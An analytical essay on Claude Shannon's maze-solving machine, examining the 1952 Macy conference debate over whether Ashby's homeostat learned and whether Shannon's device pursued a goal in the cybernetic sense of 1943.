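Shannon objected to Bigelow's proposal, and the loop of four squares described earlier illustrates one difficulty with it. The way out is through the east side of B, but the barrier that moved was beside D, and nothing happens at B to show that its direction should change. Unlike exploration, a circuit that made one change at a time would have to guess a square and a new direction, then let the finger run for perhaps 24 moves to test the guess. Each of the four squares has three alternative directions, so there are 12 single changes to try, and 54 more combinations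 if two squares have to change together. The circuit would also need extra relays to hold the old direction during each test.

### Pierce on when to forget

John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, had already written about when a machine should forget. His article "How to Build a Thinking Machine" appeared in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in August 1950 under the pen name J. J. Coupling, and also used trial and error in a maze as its example. According to cyberneticzoo's *1950 – Maze Solver*, there is no evidence that anyone built Pierce's machine. The same page summarises his argument that a machine must not learn from the first occurrence of something in some situations, but must do so in others because there will be no second chance. He also argued that it must be able to ignore or forget a learned response.

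Shannon's machine met both parts of Pierce's last requirement. It forgot a direction by overwriting it, and when it changed strategy it ignored a direction that its relays still held. But it could not vary how quickly it learned. It stored every exit the first time, whether the cause was a permanent change in the maze or a passing accident.

That could add many moves. Suppose the machine has learned the small maze, and someone holds a wire between J and G just as the finger tries to cross, then takes it away. The finger turns north into B, and J's relays now hold north. B's relays hold south, so the finger goes back and forth between the two squares, though the way to the goal is open again. The counter restores exploration after 24 moves, and the finger needs four more to reach G, making 28 moves on a route that should have taken two.

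## Did it learn?

On 20 March 1952, a year after Shannon's demonstration, the Macy group argued openly about whether W. Ross Ashby's homeostat had learned anything. The homeostat was a set of four electrical units that changed their own connections until they stopped disturbing one another. Shannon's maze solver came up as a comparison and became central to much of the argument. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, a philosophical history of the decline of cybernetics, quotes the exchange at length from the printed proceedings, with some cuts.

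### The homeostat

Ashby built the homeostat in 1947, according to Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics*. Each of its four units sent its output to the other three. A needle on each unit showed the value of one electrical variable, and the machine was stable when all four needles rested near the middle of their ranges. If someone pushed a needle aside, the change travelled to the other units and back, then either died away or grew.

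Suppose two units are connected in a loop. The first passes on 0.8 of any deviation, and the second returns 1.5 times what it receives. Each trip round the loop multiplies the deviation by 1.2, so a deviation of 10 grows to 12, then 14.4, until the needles reach the ends of their ranges. If the second unit returned only half of what it received, each trip would multiply the deviation by 0.4, and 10 would shrink to 4, then 1.6.

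The homeostat could change these multipliers by itself. Each unit had a uniselector, a 25-position rotary stepping switch of the kind used in telephone exchanges. Each position gave the unit a different set of connection strengths. *Pickering*, a set of online notes on the historian Andrew Pickering's account of cybernetics, describes how a needle that strayed too far from its midpoint tripped a relay, and the unit reconfigured itself. If the needle kept straying, the switch stepped again. Once all four needles were back within their limits, the switches stayed where they were.

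Four switches with 25 positions each have 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. At one combination a second, trying them all would take four and a half days. The machine could settle sooner because it stopped at the first stable combination it reached.

Ashby took the values in his machine's switches from a published table of random numbers. When Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer from MIT, described the machine as randomly operated, Ashby objected that its behaviour depended "determinately" on whether its variables were inside their limits. Only the order of the settings was random, and that order had nothing to do with the disturbance the machine was correcting. Shannon's rules for the finger were also fixed, but he had designed them to suit the maze.

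In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) set out to explain how a nervous system can behave adaptively if it is essentially a mechanism. Asaro describes the theory as explaining both learning and biological adaptation by a single physical mechanism. Not everyone at the Macy meeting thought Ashby's homeostat both learned and adapted.

### The argument on 20 March

Ashby began with survival. He said that an organism stays alive as long as a few essential variables remain within limits, so it is like a ship's engineer who has to keep the needles on a row of dials from going too far. He represented the environment by an operator, E, which turns what the animal does into what happens to it. The brain has to become the inverse operator, E⁻¹, and produce whatever action will lead to the result the animal needs. For example, if the environment doubled the effect of every action, the brain would have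 to halve its actions. If E has no inverse, the animal cannot find a solution and dies.

Pitts and Wiesner agreed that one could define E rigorously. Bigelow said that in general one could not if the system was strongly non-linear and had delays. He was also dissatisfied with the machine, which he said might be "a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what".

G. Evelyn Hutchinson, a zoologist and ecologist at Yale, doubted that the stepping of the switches resembled the way simple animals search. Ashby answered that observers had described random trying in difficult situations in everything from the single-celled *Paramecium* upwards. When the radiologist Henry Quastler suggested that organisms might have other ways of finding favourable conditions, Ashby said he knew of none. His answer was bold, since the group had watched Shannon's finger reach its goal by a systematic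 search, though the finger was not an organism.

Bigelow then asked how the random discovery of an equilibrium was comparable to a learning process. Ashby replied that it didn't matter, and that Bigelow's opinion was as good as his. Bigelow said that an animal in a maze does something people call learning, and asked in what way the homeostat did something like that. Wiesner remarked that Shannon and a colleague, whose name Malapi-Nelson gives as "Marceu", had come close to having a learning machine. Bigelow said that this was the point. He granted that the homeostat found a solution, but wondered why that "necessarily implies that it learns anything".

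Ashby answered that, introspection aside, the word "learning" rests on observations of exactly this sort. J. Z. Young, a British zoologist who worked on nervous systems, objected that the homeostat showed no change of state. For him, the essence of learning was that a system has different properties after going through a procedure. Ashby asked whether an animal behaves differently after it has learned something. Bigelow said yes, and Ashby replied, "Well, the homeostat behaves differently."

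Bigelow responded by describing a box with a hole in the bottom and a ball bearing inside, which someone keeps banging until the ball falls through. He said this was a way of learning in Ashby's sense. Pitts thought the homeostat "a bit better than that". Bigelow asked whether the homeostat was a learning device as it stood, and Pitts said that it was. McCulloch then asked whether Bigelow would consider Shannon's mechanical mouse a learning device, and Bigelow replied, "Surely." McCulloch concluded that, in that case, the homeostat was a learning device "in just that sense Shannon's mouse learns how to run one maze".

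McCulloch could have meant either of Shannon's machines, and the argument is the same for both. The group had seen the finger, but Sugimoto points out that publications of the time did not make clear that there were two machines.

### Testing the criteria

Ashby's last argument against Bigelow has a gap. Bigelow had agreed that an animal that has learned something behaves differently, but an animal with a broken leg also behaves differently, without having learned anything. Ashby needed the converse, that a change in behaviour is enough for learning, and he comes close to asserting it in his remark about the objective sense of the word.

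Bigelow used the box to challenge the converse claim, that a lasting change in behaviour is enough to count as learning. The box rattles when someone bangs it, but once the ball has fallen out, it never rattles again. Anyone who denies that the box has learned, as nearly everyone would, must accept that a lasting change in behaviour isn't enough.

Ashby left a further condition of his theory out of this exchange. Di Paolo (2006), in a lecture on Ashby, describes the problem as identifying the changes that "show as learning" and finding why they tend to make the whole better adapted. Requiring better adaptation would exclude the broken leg, and it would also exclude the box unless someone decides that an empty box is better adapted than a full one. Nothing in the box responds to whether the ball is still inside, whereas the homeostat's relays trip when a needle leaves its range.

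Young's criterion for learning, that the machine has different properties afterward, was reasonable, but he applied it wrongly. After the homeostat has searched, its switches stay in their new positions, so its properties have changed. He would have been right only about a disturbance small enough for the needles to absorb without tripping a relay. His criterion also could not have helped Bigelow, because a box without a ball has different properties from a box with one.

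The two machines differ from the box when someone sets the same task again. If the operator puts the finger back at the start, it goes straight to the goal. If he gives one of the homeostat's needles the same push as before, the needles return to the middle and the switches don't move. If he puts the ball back in the box, he has to bang the box for about as long as he did the first time.

The reason is that Shannon's machine stores directions in its relays, separately from the position of the finger, and the homeostat stores connection strengths in its switches, separately from the positions of the needles. An operator can therefore move the finger or the needles back without erasing the result of the search. The box stores only the position of the ball, so putting the ball back erases everything. Bigelow could reply that putting the ball back is like clearing Shannon's relays, but nobody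 has to clear the relays to run the maze again. This difference would be a good reason for Pitts to rank the homeostat above the box, though Malapi-Nelson doesn't quote him giving one.

The table applies these tests, and two harder ones, to all three devices.

| Test | Finger machine | Homeostat | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has different properties afterwards (Young) | Yes | Yes, if a switch has stepped | Yes |
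| Behaves differently afterwards (Ashby's reply to Bigelow) | Yes | Yes, if a switch has stepped | Yes |
| Repeats the solution when someone sets the same task again | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeps an old solution while finding a conflicting one | No | No | No |
| Solves a new problem faster because of earlier ones | No | No | No |

Ashby knew that when a new disturbance made the homeostat's switches step, the machine lost the settings that had dealt with the previous one. Almost two years before the meeting, he had begun thinking about a larger machine called DAMS, for Dispersive and Multi-stable System. Its neon tubes, which conducted only above a certain voltage, were meant to let parts of the machine separate once they had adapted, while the rest went on searching. According to Malapi-Nelson, Ashby watched DAMS for two years and it never settled into any stable pattern.

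The last test is the hardest. If one combination in 20 is stable for any given disturbance, and the combinations that suit one disturbance are no more likely than others to suit the next, the homeostat has to try about as many combinations for its hundredth problem as for its first, roughly 20. Shannon's finger likewise needed its usual 100 to 200 moves for each unfamiliar maze, however many it had already solved.

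McCulloch's argument assumes that the mouse learns and that the homeostat does what the mouse does when it learns one maze. Bigelow granted that the mouse learns. The comparison with the homeostat also holds if learning means finding a solution and then repeating it without another search. Bigelow could still have pointed to differences of degree. The homeostat's switches held between 18 and 19 binary digits, compared with 50 in the finger machine's memory, and stepping any one switch could spoil the settings of the other three. Shannon's machine could also add directions for new squares to those it already had.

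Bigelow may have preferred the mouse for another reason. Ashby noted in his diary that Bigelow was "very insistent" that random searching had no advantage over systematic searching. He was right as a matter of engineering, and Shannon's machine did search systematically. But how a machine searches is separate from what it retains, and Bigelow's original question was about learning. Someone who thinks learning has to carry over to new problems should reject the other premise, that the mouse learned at all.

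### Did the room give in?

Malapi-Nelson holds that the group could not consistently reject Ashby's claim that the homeostat learned. Bigelow had written the 1943 paper that gave cybernetics its approach to behaviour, together with Wiener and Rosenblueth. The paper proposed studying an object through changes that an observer can detect from outside, ignoring its internal organisation. On Malapi-Nelson's reading, anyone who accepted this approach had to count it as learning when an object behaved differently after coping with a changed environment. He argues that when Ashby pointed out that the homeostat behaved differently, the audience stopped resisting almost at once and accepted that the machine literally learned.

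This reading has some support. Nobody in the passages Malapi-Nelson quotes finds an answer to McCulloch, Pitts says outright that the homeostat is a learning device, and Ashby wrote in his diary that the day had been "highly successful". But the order of the remarks doesn't fit a sudden collapse. Bigelow produced his box after Ashby's supposedly decisive reply, and on the next page he was still asking whether the homeostat was a learning device. In the remarks Malapi-Nelson quotes, Bigelow never says that it is, and grants only that the mouse is.

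The people who defended the homeostat had not changed their positions either. Pitts had supported Ashby about the operator E early in the session. McCulloch had been convinced for years, and had already made a stronger claim than that machines could learn. *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians* (Husbands and Holland, 2012) reports that he told a medical symposium in London in 1949 that he had shown that machines "can and do have ideas and purposes".

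Hutchinson's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson asked him whether the learning in Ashby's homeostat was roughly the same sort as the learning in an ecological system, and he said it definitely was. Few people would say that a lake learns the way a rat does, so by accepting the comparison Hutchinson put the homeostat's learning into a very broad category. He also did not withdraw his earlier doubt that the homeostat searched as animals do.

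Behaviourism did not oblige anyone to agree with Ashby. Someone who judges by behaviour must still decide which behaviour counts as learning. Requiring fewer errors over a long series of unfamiliar mazes, for example, would be as behavioural a test as Ashby's. Bigelow's objection about the box was also behavioural, since he described only what an observer could see from outside. He could reject Ashby's use of "learning" without retracting anything he had written in 1943.

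McCulloch also limited his conclusion to the sense in which the mouse learns one maze. Malapi-Nelson italicises "one" and later writes that the group had granted the homeostat the same level of learning as mice that could solve a maze once before someone rewired them. That level is well short of literal learning for all purposes. His description of the mice is also wrong about Shannon's machine, which did not need rewiring for a new maze.

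Hayles (1994), in *Boundary Disputes*, notices a tension throughout the Macy transcripts between defining problems narrowly enough to measure and broadly enough to matter. She treats Shannon's mouse and Ashby's homeostat as two of the devices through which the group came to describe people and machines in the same terms, and observes that speakers drew broad implications from narrow problems. Malapi-Nelson similarly draws a broad conclusion from McCulloch's sentence. The quoted exchange supports a narrower one, that anyone who says Shannon's mouse learned one maze has to say something similar about the homeostat. The argument over learning takes up about four of the 36 pages of the session printed as Ashby's *Homeostasis*, and the rest of the record is no more likely to show that many participants changed their minds.

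### More than one solved maze

In 1951, some of the questions to Shannon had implied a higher standard for learning. Bigelow asked about finding the shortest path by repetition, and Savage asked when a better way is worth seeking. Nobody presented these as tests of learning, but they are better tests than anything in the exchange with Ashby, because a machine can pass them only by improving on a solution that already works.

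Repetition under the goal strategy could not shorten the finger's route, but restoring exploration before each run could. Assume that barriers close all the outer sides of the open two-by-two block described earlier. On the first run, the finger took three moves to reach a goal one square north of the start, and left the direction east stored in the starting square. If it explores again, it turns anticlockwise from east to north and reaches the goal in one move.

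The second run found a shorter route, but a third exploring run loses it. The starting square now holds north, so the finger turns away from north, strikes the west and south barriers, and leaves by the east. This restores the three-move route, with exactly the directions that the memory held after the first run. The machine would keep alternating between the short route and the long one for as long as anyone kept exploring. It can find a shorter route this way, but it cannot detect that the route is shorter. A circuit that could do so would need a record of how many moves the best route had taken, and perhaps 50 more relays to keep that route's directions while the finger tried another.

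Savage's question remains even for a machine with such a circuit, because looking for a better route takes moves too. Suppose another search takes *c* extra moves and has a probability *p* of finding a route shorter by *d* moves, and the finger will make *n* more runs before the maze changes. On average the search saves *n* × *p* × *d* moves, so it is worth making only if this is more than *c*. If a search takes 150 moves and has an even chance of saving two moves per run, it is worth making only if the finger will make more than 150 further runs. Keeping the first route was sensible for a demonstration in which the finger ran the maze a few times, but it would be a poor policy for a maze that stayed the same for years.

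Shannon's machine had no estimate of any of these quantities. Shannon chose its policy, and the machine applied that same policy in every maze.

Minsky and Edmonds's network of artificial neurons, SNARC, improved gradually. Each connection had some probability of passing on a signal, and a reward raised that probability for recently active connections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reward moves a probability a tenth of the way towards 100%. If the simulated rat made a particular turn half the time, it would make that turn 55% of the time after one reward and about 83% of the time after ten.

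Because it changes gradually, a network of SNARC's kind needs many runs to learn a usable route, while Shannon's machine stored one in a single run. But gradual change also means that one misleading event does little harm. In the earlier example, one contact with a wire held briefly in the finger's way was enough to spoil a learned route, whereas a single failure in SNARC would have left most of its accumulated preference in place.

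Unlike in Shannon's machine, success in SNARC changed the memory itself, so SNARC was much closer to Hull's theory of habit. SNARC was still not guaranteed to find the shortest path, because a reward at the end of a long route also strengthens the turns on that route.

### Shannon's own definition

In *Computers and Automata* (1953), Shannon wrote that learning, like thinking and consciousness, is hard to define precisely in a way that satisfies everyone interested. He offered what he called a rough formulation. It starts with an organism or machine, a class of environments in which it can be placed, and a measure of its success there that works over periods short compared with its life. If success by this measure tends to improve over time for that class of environments, it is learning to adapt to them, relative to that measure.

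Shannon added that learning can be a matter of degree, and is greater when the class of environments is broader and more complex. His example was a chess machine that wins more often as it gets older. The environments are its opponents, and the measure of success is the number of games it wins.

His definition handles Bigelow's box better than anything said in March 1952. If someone chooses "the ball is out" as the measure of success, the box improves. But its class of environments includes little besides being banged, so it learns almost nothing. The definition also shows why people disagreed about such cases, because a machine learns only relative to a measure that an observer has to choose.

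How much Shannon's own machine learned depends on the meaning of "for the class of environments". The phrase could mean that the machine gets better within each environment after spending time in it. By that standard the maze solver does very well, since its second run is free of errors in any solvable maze. The phrase could also mean that the machine gets better at the class as a whole, so that experience of some members helps with others. By that standard the maze solver learned nothing, since its hundredth new maze took as long as its first. The chess example suggests this stricter meaning, because a machine that had to start afresh with each opponent would hardly be learning chess.

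Shannon didn't say which he intended, and he didn't apply the definition to the mouse. He introduced the mouse as one of several attempts to build simple learning machines, and said it showed certain abilities "at a very primitive level". One was the ability to add new information to a partial solution and correlate it with what was already there, which neither the box nor the homeostat could do.

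In the same paper, Shannon listed four ways a game-playing machine might learn. It could try things and keep what works, imitate a better opponent, receive approval or correction from a teacher, or analyse its own mistakes to work out general principles. His maze solver used a form of the first method, and SNARC was closer to learning by approval. No machine of the time did much of the fourth. Shannon wrote that learning game players reminded him of Mark Twain's comment that everybody talks about the weather but nobody does anything about it.

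In the article printed just before Shannon's in the journal, the British computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes set a standard that no existing machine could meet. He argued that the writer of a learning program foresees in general terms everything that anyone can teach it, and so still decides, indirectly, what the machine will do. A "generalized" learning program would instead let an operator teach the machine things the programmer had never thought of. Wilkes thought this would need entirely new ideas, and that progress had stalled.

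Shannon's machine is a clear case of what Wilkes found unsatisfying. Shannon had foreseen that the machine would face a maze on a board of 25 squares with one contact to find, though he had not foreseen each particular maze. However the partitions were arranged, the finger could not learn to return to its starting square after reaching the goal, or to take the shortest route.

### By present definitions

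The usual textbook definition of machine learning, from Tom Mitchell's *Machine Learning* (1997), is close to Shannon's. A program learns from experience if its measured performance on some class of tasks improves with that experience. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined learning as changes that let a system do better next time on "the task or tasks drawn from the same population", a definition given to students in the National University of Singapore's *CS 3243* (2004).

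Whether the finger machine learned depends on how we read the "or" in Simon's definition. If doing the same task better is enough, it learned, because its second run through a maze had no errors. If the next task must be a new one from the same population, the machine fails when the population is all solvable mazes on the board, but passes when it is runs to one goal in one maze from different starting squares. For example, in the small maze with the blind alley, the finger began its only exploratory run at S. An operator could then put it down in B, where no run had begun, and it would reach the goal in two moves.

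That is a real but limited kind of generalisation. It works only because the finger had already passed through B and left a direction there. In a square that the finger has never entered, the machine has no stored direction and cannot infer a good one from the squares around it. Engineers now usually test a learning system on cases like this, which they keep out of its training, to see whether it has picked up a pattern or merely stored answers.

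A present-day engineer would probably call the stored directions a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation, and say it was kept in a table. Reinforcement learning usually produces a policy by adjusting a system's behaviour according to reward, but Shannon's machine did not use reward to fill its table. "Search with a memory" is therefore a more exact description of it than "reinforcement learning", and SNARC has a better claim to be an early example of reinforcement learning.

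*Learning*, an entry in Principia Cybernetica Web's cybernetics dictionary, defines learning as "growing success in a fixed environment". It distinguishes learning from problem solving, which means deciding how to get from the present state to a desired one, and from adaptation, which means changing in response to a changing environment. By these definitions, the finger's first run was problem solving, the improvement on its second run was learning, and the new search after Shannon moved the barriers was adaptation. The homeostat's response to being disturbed was also mostly adaptation, which partly supports Bigelow's position in 1952. Ashby would have objected to the division, since his theory explained learning and adaptation by the same mechanism.

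According to the title of a photograph in the Computer History Museum's collection, Shannon's mouse maze "demonstrated machine learning". This is correct by the broader definitions, as long as it means learning one maze at a time.

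## Did it pursue a goal?

Shannon called the metal contact in the maze the goal, and the other speakers in 1951 used the word freely and hardly argued over it. The argument was taking place in the journal *Philosophy of Science*. It had begun with a 1943 paper, and the latest round had appeared in October 1950, five months before the meeting. Bigelow, who co-wrote the 1943 paper, asked Shannon mostly about routes and memory. The guest list may partly explain why the speakers argued so little about the word. According to Malapi-Nelson, the organisers invited a professional philosopher, Filmer Northrop, to the first of the ten conferences and to none of the others.

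### The 1943 definition

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classified behaviour by comparing what an object does to its surroundings with what the surroundings do to it. The same scheme covered animals and machines. "Behaviour" meant any change in an object relative to its surroundings, and they narrowed it in three steps:

1. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy. A thrown stone is passive.
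2. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite "correlation", in time or space, with another object or event.
3. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it, so that the remaining difference between the object's state and the goal keeps correcting what the object does.

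"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues that only some machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is built to have no purpose. A clock moves in an orderly way but not towards any final condition. A gun has no purpose of its own, since someone can fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target, however, is purposeful in itself.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, defines purposeful behavior as behavior that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The paper admits that this definition is vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but keeps the concept of purpose because of voluntary action. Someone who lifts a glass of water to drink chooses the purpose, and the muscles follow without a separate decision about each contraction.

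The thermostat, which doesn't appear in the 1943 paper, is the simplest case. Psychologists and philosophers were already describing thermostats as teleological in 1916 and 1917, according to *Organisms as Agents*, a history of these ideas (Nahas 2025). Suppose the setting is 20 degrees, the room is at 17, and we treat the thermostat and heater as one object. Its behaviour is active, because the energy comes from the heater's fuel and not from the cold air. The final condition is a room at 20 degrees. Negative feedback controls the heater, as the third step requires. A simple on-off thermostat only has to register whether the room is above or below 20 degrees, not by how much.

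Rosenblueth and colleagues were inconsistent about whether purpose requires feedback. They gave examples of purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a frog that strikes at a fly too quickly for its eyes to correct the movement. But they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because signals from the goal are needed at some time. Nahas suggests that the frog needs a signal from the fly only to start the strike, while a target-seeking torpedo needs signals from its target throughout its course.

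### Taylor's objections and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to nearly every step. He pointed out that, under the definition of behaviour, a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. The paper he was criticising did not define "correlation", and he took it to mean any mutual relationship between two things. On that reading, the second step is very easy to satisfy, since even a stone that rolls downhill ends up in a definite spatial relation to the ground. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless object without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

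His best-known example concerned the third step. As Malapi-Nelson describes it, a ship pulls a torpedo towards itself by a rope tied to the torpedo's nose. If a wave pushes the torpedo off course, the rope pulls it back, and it eventually hits the ship. The torpedo seems to meet the conditions for a teleological machine, though hardly anyone would say that it was seeking the ship.

Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied to Taylor in the same issue, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They complained that he objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. According to Malapi-Nelson, they dismissed some of the objections as merely verbal and thought Taylor was relying on a Newtonian picture of causes that didn't suit complex systems. One of their examples, which appears in *The Engineering of Purpose*, is a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked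 what important difference replacing the human driver with mechanical sense organs and controls would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour.

If purpose is a pattern in the car's movements, as one side held, replacing the driver does not affect whether the car's behaviour is purposeful. Taylor argued in a rejoinder that purposeful behaviour requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, though either could be tacit. On his view, the car's movements are only evidence of a purpose, and they are good evidence because cars usually have drivers.

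The 1943 definition excludes the torpedo pulled by a rope, because the ship supplies the energy that moves it, so its behaviour is passive and fails the first step. But Nahas notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener revised their scheme in 1950 to allow for passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle, and so gave up this defence. They could still distinguish between a force and a signal. A rope drags the torpedo, whereas a sound from the ship only causes the torpedo to turn its own rudder. McCulloch and Pitts made this distinction the basis of the theory in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, a summary written for a conference on teleological mechanisms. They held that information goes round the circuit and that the energy involved does not matter.

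In *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, Wimsatt (1970) observed that critics such as Taylor mainly attacked the authors' refusal to look inside the object and their use of the word "teleological". Both sides accepted the idea of feedback more or less on intuition. With Shannon's machine, however, the feedback itself is in doubt.

### Applying the definition to the finger

The machine's behaviour was active, because its motors moved the finger and the contact supplied none of the energy. It also had a final condition, with the finger touching the contact and the motors stopped. Unlike a clock, the machine was therefore purposeful in the broad sense of the second step.

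It fails the third step because Shannon's circuit registered neither the distance to the goal nor its direction. During the first run, the contact did not affect the finger until the finger touched it, which ended the run. If the operator of the small maze had put the contact in B instead of G, the finger would have made the same first two moves and stopped in B.

Signals from the barriers did change what the finger did next. But Shannon noted that reversing the sign of either of the machine's feedback loops would do no harm. The rules make this plausible. If an engineer swapped the wires of the north-south motor before a first run, the command for north would drive the finger south, and the finger would try the sides of each square clockwise instead of anticlockwise. It would still try all four in a fixed order, and the relays would still store the last exit, so it would still find the goal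 and be able to return to it.

Reversing the sign of the feedback would make a thermostat heat a warm room and leave a cold one alone, and it would make a torpedo steer away from its target. The sign matters in these devices because their feedback has to reduce an error, whereas the feedback in Shannon's machine only had to make the finger try another side.

A machine can tolerate a reversed sign and still correct errors. If someone reversed a connection in Ashby's homeostat and the needles ran out of range, its switches would step through settings until the needles steadied again. The new settings would reduce deviations, whereas nothing in Shannon's circuit reduced the finger's distance from the contact in that way.

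The second run is closer to the frog's strike. At the end of the first run, one signal from the goal switched the machine to the goal strategy. On the second run, the finger followed the stored directions and received no further signal from the goal until it arrived.

| Case | Source of energy | Final condition | When signals from the goal direct the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Its own | None | Never |
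| Thermostat with heater | Its own | Room at the set temperature | Throughout |
| Target-seeking torpedo | Its own | Hits the target | Throughout |
| Frog striking at a fly | Its own | Catches the fly | Before the strike |
| Finger, first run | Its own | Touches the contact | Never |
| Finger, second run | Its own | Touches the contact | Before the run |

"Search followed by replay" therefore describes the machine better than goal-seeking in the teleological sense of 1943, although "replay" understates what it could do. The stored directions worked from every square the finger had visited, whereas a recording of the motor commands would work from only one starting square. The directions partly served the purpose that signals from the target serve for a torpedo, but they led the finger to where the contact had been at the end of the last search.

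### A maze with no goal

Von Foerster asked Shannon what would happen if there were no goal. Shannon answered that the finger would keep searching, going through every square again and again. This follows from the exploration strategy, which ends only when the finger reaches the contact.

The answer creates a difficulty for the 1943 definition, under which a goal is a relation to another object or event. With no contact on the board, there is nothing for the finger to reach. Its patrol, like the movement of the clock, is orderly but has no final condition, so it is not purposeful. If the operator pushes a contact into a square that the finger will enter 50 moves later, the behaviour becomes purposeful at once, although the next 49 moves are the same as they would have been without the contact.

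Philosophers call this the problem of the missing goal object. Israel Scheffler raised it against Rosenblueth and his colleagues in a 1959 article, "Thoughts on Teleology". People look for things that don't exist, and a prospector in hills without gold is still looking for gold. A definition that requires a relation to an actual object can't cover these searches.

One way to repair the definition is to describe what the object would do if the goal were there. Tugby argues in *Teleology* that an end can explain something even if the end never comes about. A knife is for cutting even if it never cuts anything, and he thinks such statements are at least partly about what the thing can do now. The patrolling finger is likewise capable of stopping at a contact, so it could count as searching for one.

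This repair is too broad, however. Bigelow's ball bearing, rattling in a box with no hole, would drop out if there were one, but nobody would say that it was looking for a hole. The finger differs from the ball in that its rules guarantee it will reach the contact if there is an open path, and touching the contact changes how it behaves on the next run. Anyone who says that the finger was searching has to rely on differences like these, and Shannon had to open up the machine to explain them. An observer who saw only the patrol could just as well say that the finger's goal was to visit every square.

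### Moving the contact

The finger differs most clearly from the torpedo when the contact is moved after the machine has learned a route. A torpedo turns when the ship does, but Shannon's finger kept going to the contact's old position. Rosenblueth and colleagues noted that continuous feedback is especially useful when the goal moves.

Suppose the finger has learned the small maze, with east stored for S and J and south for B. The operator moves the contact from G to B, the blind alley north of J, and puts the finger back at S. The finger goes east to J and east again to G, where it finds no contact. The only way out of G is west, back to J, and J's relays send it east to G again. It goes back and forth between these two squares until the move counter restores exploration after 24 moves. By then it has been in J, one square from the contact, 12 times. It then returns to J, turns north, and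 reaches the contact on its 26th move, although the shortest route from S takes only two.

The 1943 definition gives no clear answer about the goal during this run, because it depends on how an observer may interpret the behaviour but doesn't specify how long the observer has to watch. An observer who watched the first two moves would probably say that the finger was heading for G. After 20 moves, shuttling between J and G might look like the goal. Someone who watched all 26 could say that the finger was seeking the contact and took a long time to find it.

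### Whose goal was it?

The operator decided where the contact went, and Shannon had decided that touching it would stop the motors. One could argue from this that the goal was theirs and that the machine had none.

McCulloch and Pitts thought a goal set from outside could still be the machine's. They called a feedback device a "servo" if someone outside the circuit can change the value it seeks, as by turning a thermostat's dial. They also separated what gives a machine a goal from what defines that goal. In their view, a machine has a goal because of activity in closed circuits, and the goal is defined by whatever the machine can compute from the differences it can detect.

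Shannon's machine had a closed circuit that ran from the motors through the maze and back through the finger. The machine could detect a barrier, an open side and the contact. On this account, its goal could only have been to touch the contact. The goal could not have been to reach a particular square, since moving the contact changed no setting inside the machine, or to take a short route, since the circuit didn't compare lengths.

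But McCulloch and Pitts also held that feedback regulates only if it opposes the change that triggered it, and the finger's feedback did not do this with respect to the goal. This seems a better reason to doubt that the machine pursued a goal than the operator's choice of square, since the crew that fires a torpedo also chooses its target, and the torpedo still follows the ship.

Nahas traces a stricter standard for purpose to Aristotle and Kant, who distinguished extrinsic from intrinsic purpose. Extrinsic purpose is given to a thing, such as a knife, by its maker or user, while intrinsic purpose comes from the thing's own activity, as in a living organism. When Rosenblueth and colleagues called the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", they meant only that reaching a goal was part of how it worked. Nahas argues that they lost the older distinction, and that a goal must belong to an agent.

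Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, similarly base goals on the activity by which a living system maintains itself. An animal that never finds food dies, but Shannon's machine was in the same condition whether or not the finger found the contact. By this standard it had no goal of its own, and neither does a thermostat or a torpedo. The position is consistent, but it makes the details of the circuit irrelevant, because even a machine that tracked a moving contact perfectly would have no goal of its own.

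### Two formal tests

The phrase "may be interpreted" was the weakest part of the 1943 definition, because an observer can interpret any movement as directed to something. Even a random walk gets the highest possible score if the observer awards points only for that exact walk. A useful test has to show when the interpretation is a good one.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed such a test. It compares two ways of explaining what a system does. One treats the system as a device, with a rule that connects what it senses to what it does. The other treats it as an agent, with a goal and a tendency to choose the best action for reaching it. Both explanations start with a probability of one half. If the agent explanation gives the observed actions a probability of *A*, and the device explanation gives them a probability of *D*, then Bayes' rule gives:

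P(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

In their informal examples, a falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the shape of its path. A network that plays the board game Go well is better described as an agent, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its internal numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

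Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that moved among walls and coloured balloons on a grid, which is close enough to Shannon's maze for us to apply their formulas to the finger. In their version, a device reacts only to its last action and to what is directly ahead. An agent knows the maze and usually takes the best of the four directions, but sometimes makes a mistake. If there is always one best direction, and the system takes it *k* times in *T* attempts, the agent explanation gives the attempts this probability:

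*A* = 1 / [3^(*T*−*k*) × (*T* + 1) × C(*T*, *k*)]

Here C(*T*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts were the best. For the device, each situation it meets *n* times multiplies *D* by 6 × (the product of the factorials of how often it took each direction) / (*n* + 3)!. This factor is larger when the device reacts consistently.

On its first run through the small maze, the finger made 19 attempts, 13 of which struck barriers. Only four of the 19 were in the best direction. If touching the contact at G is the only goal we consider, *A* is about one in 1.1 trillion. *D* is higher, at about one in 13 billion if the finger starts facing north, because the finger's reactions were fairly regular. For example, it tried west every time it faced a barrier to the north. The probability that it was an agent is therefore about 1%.

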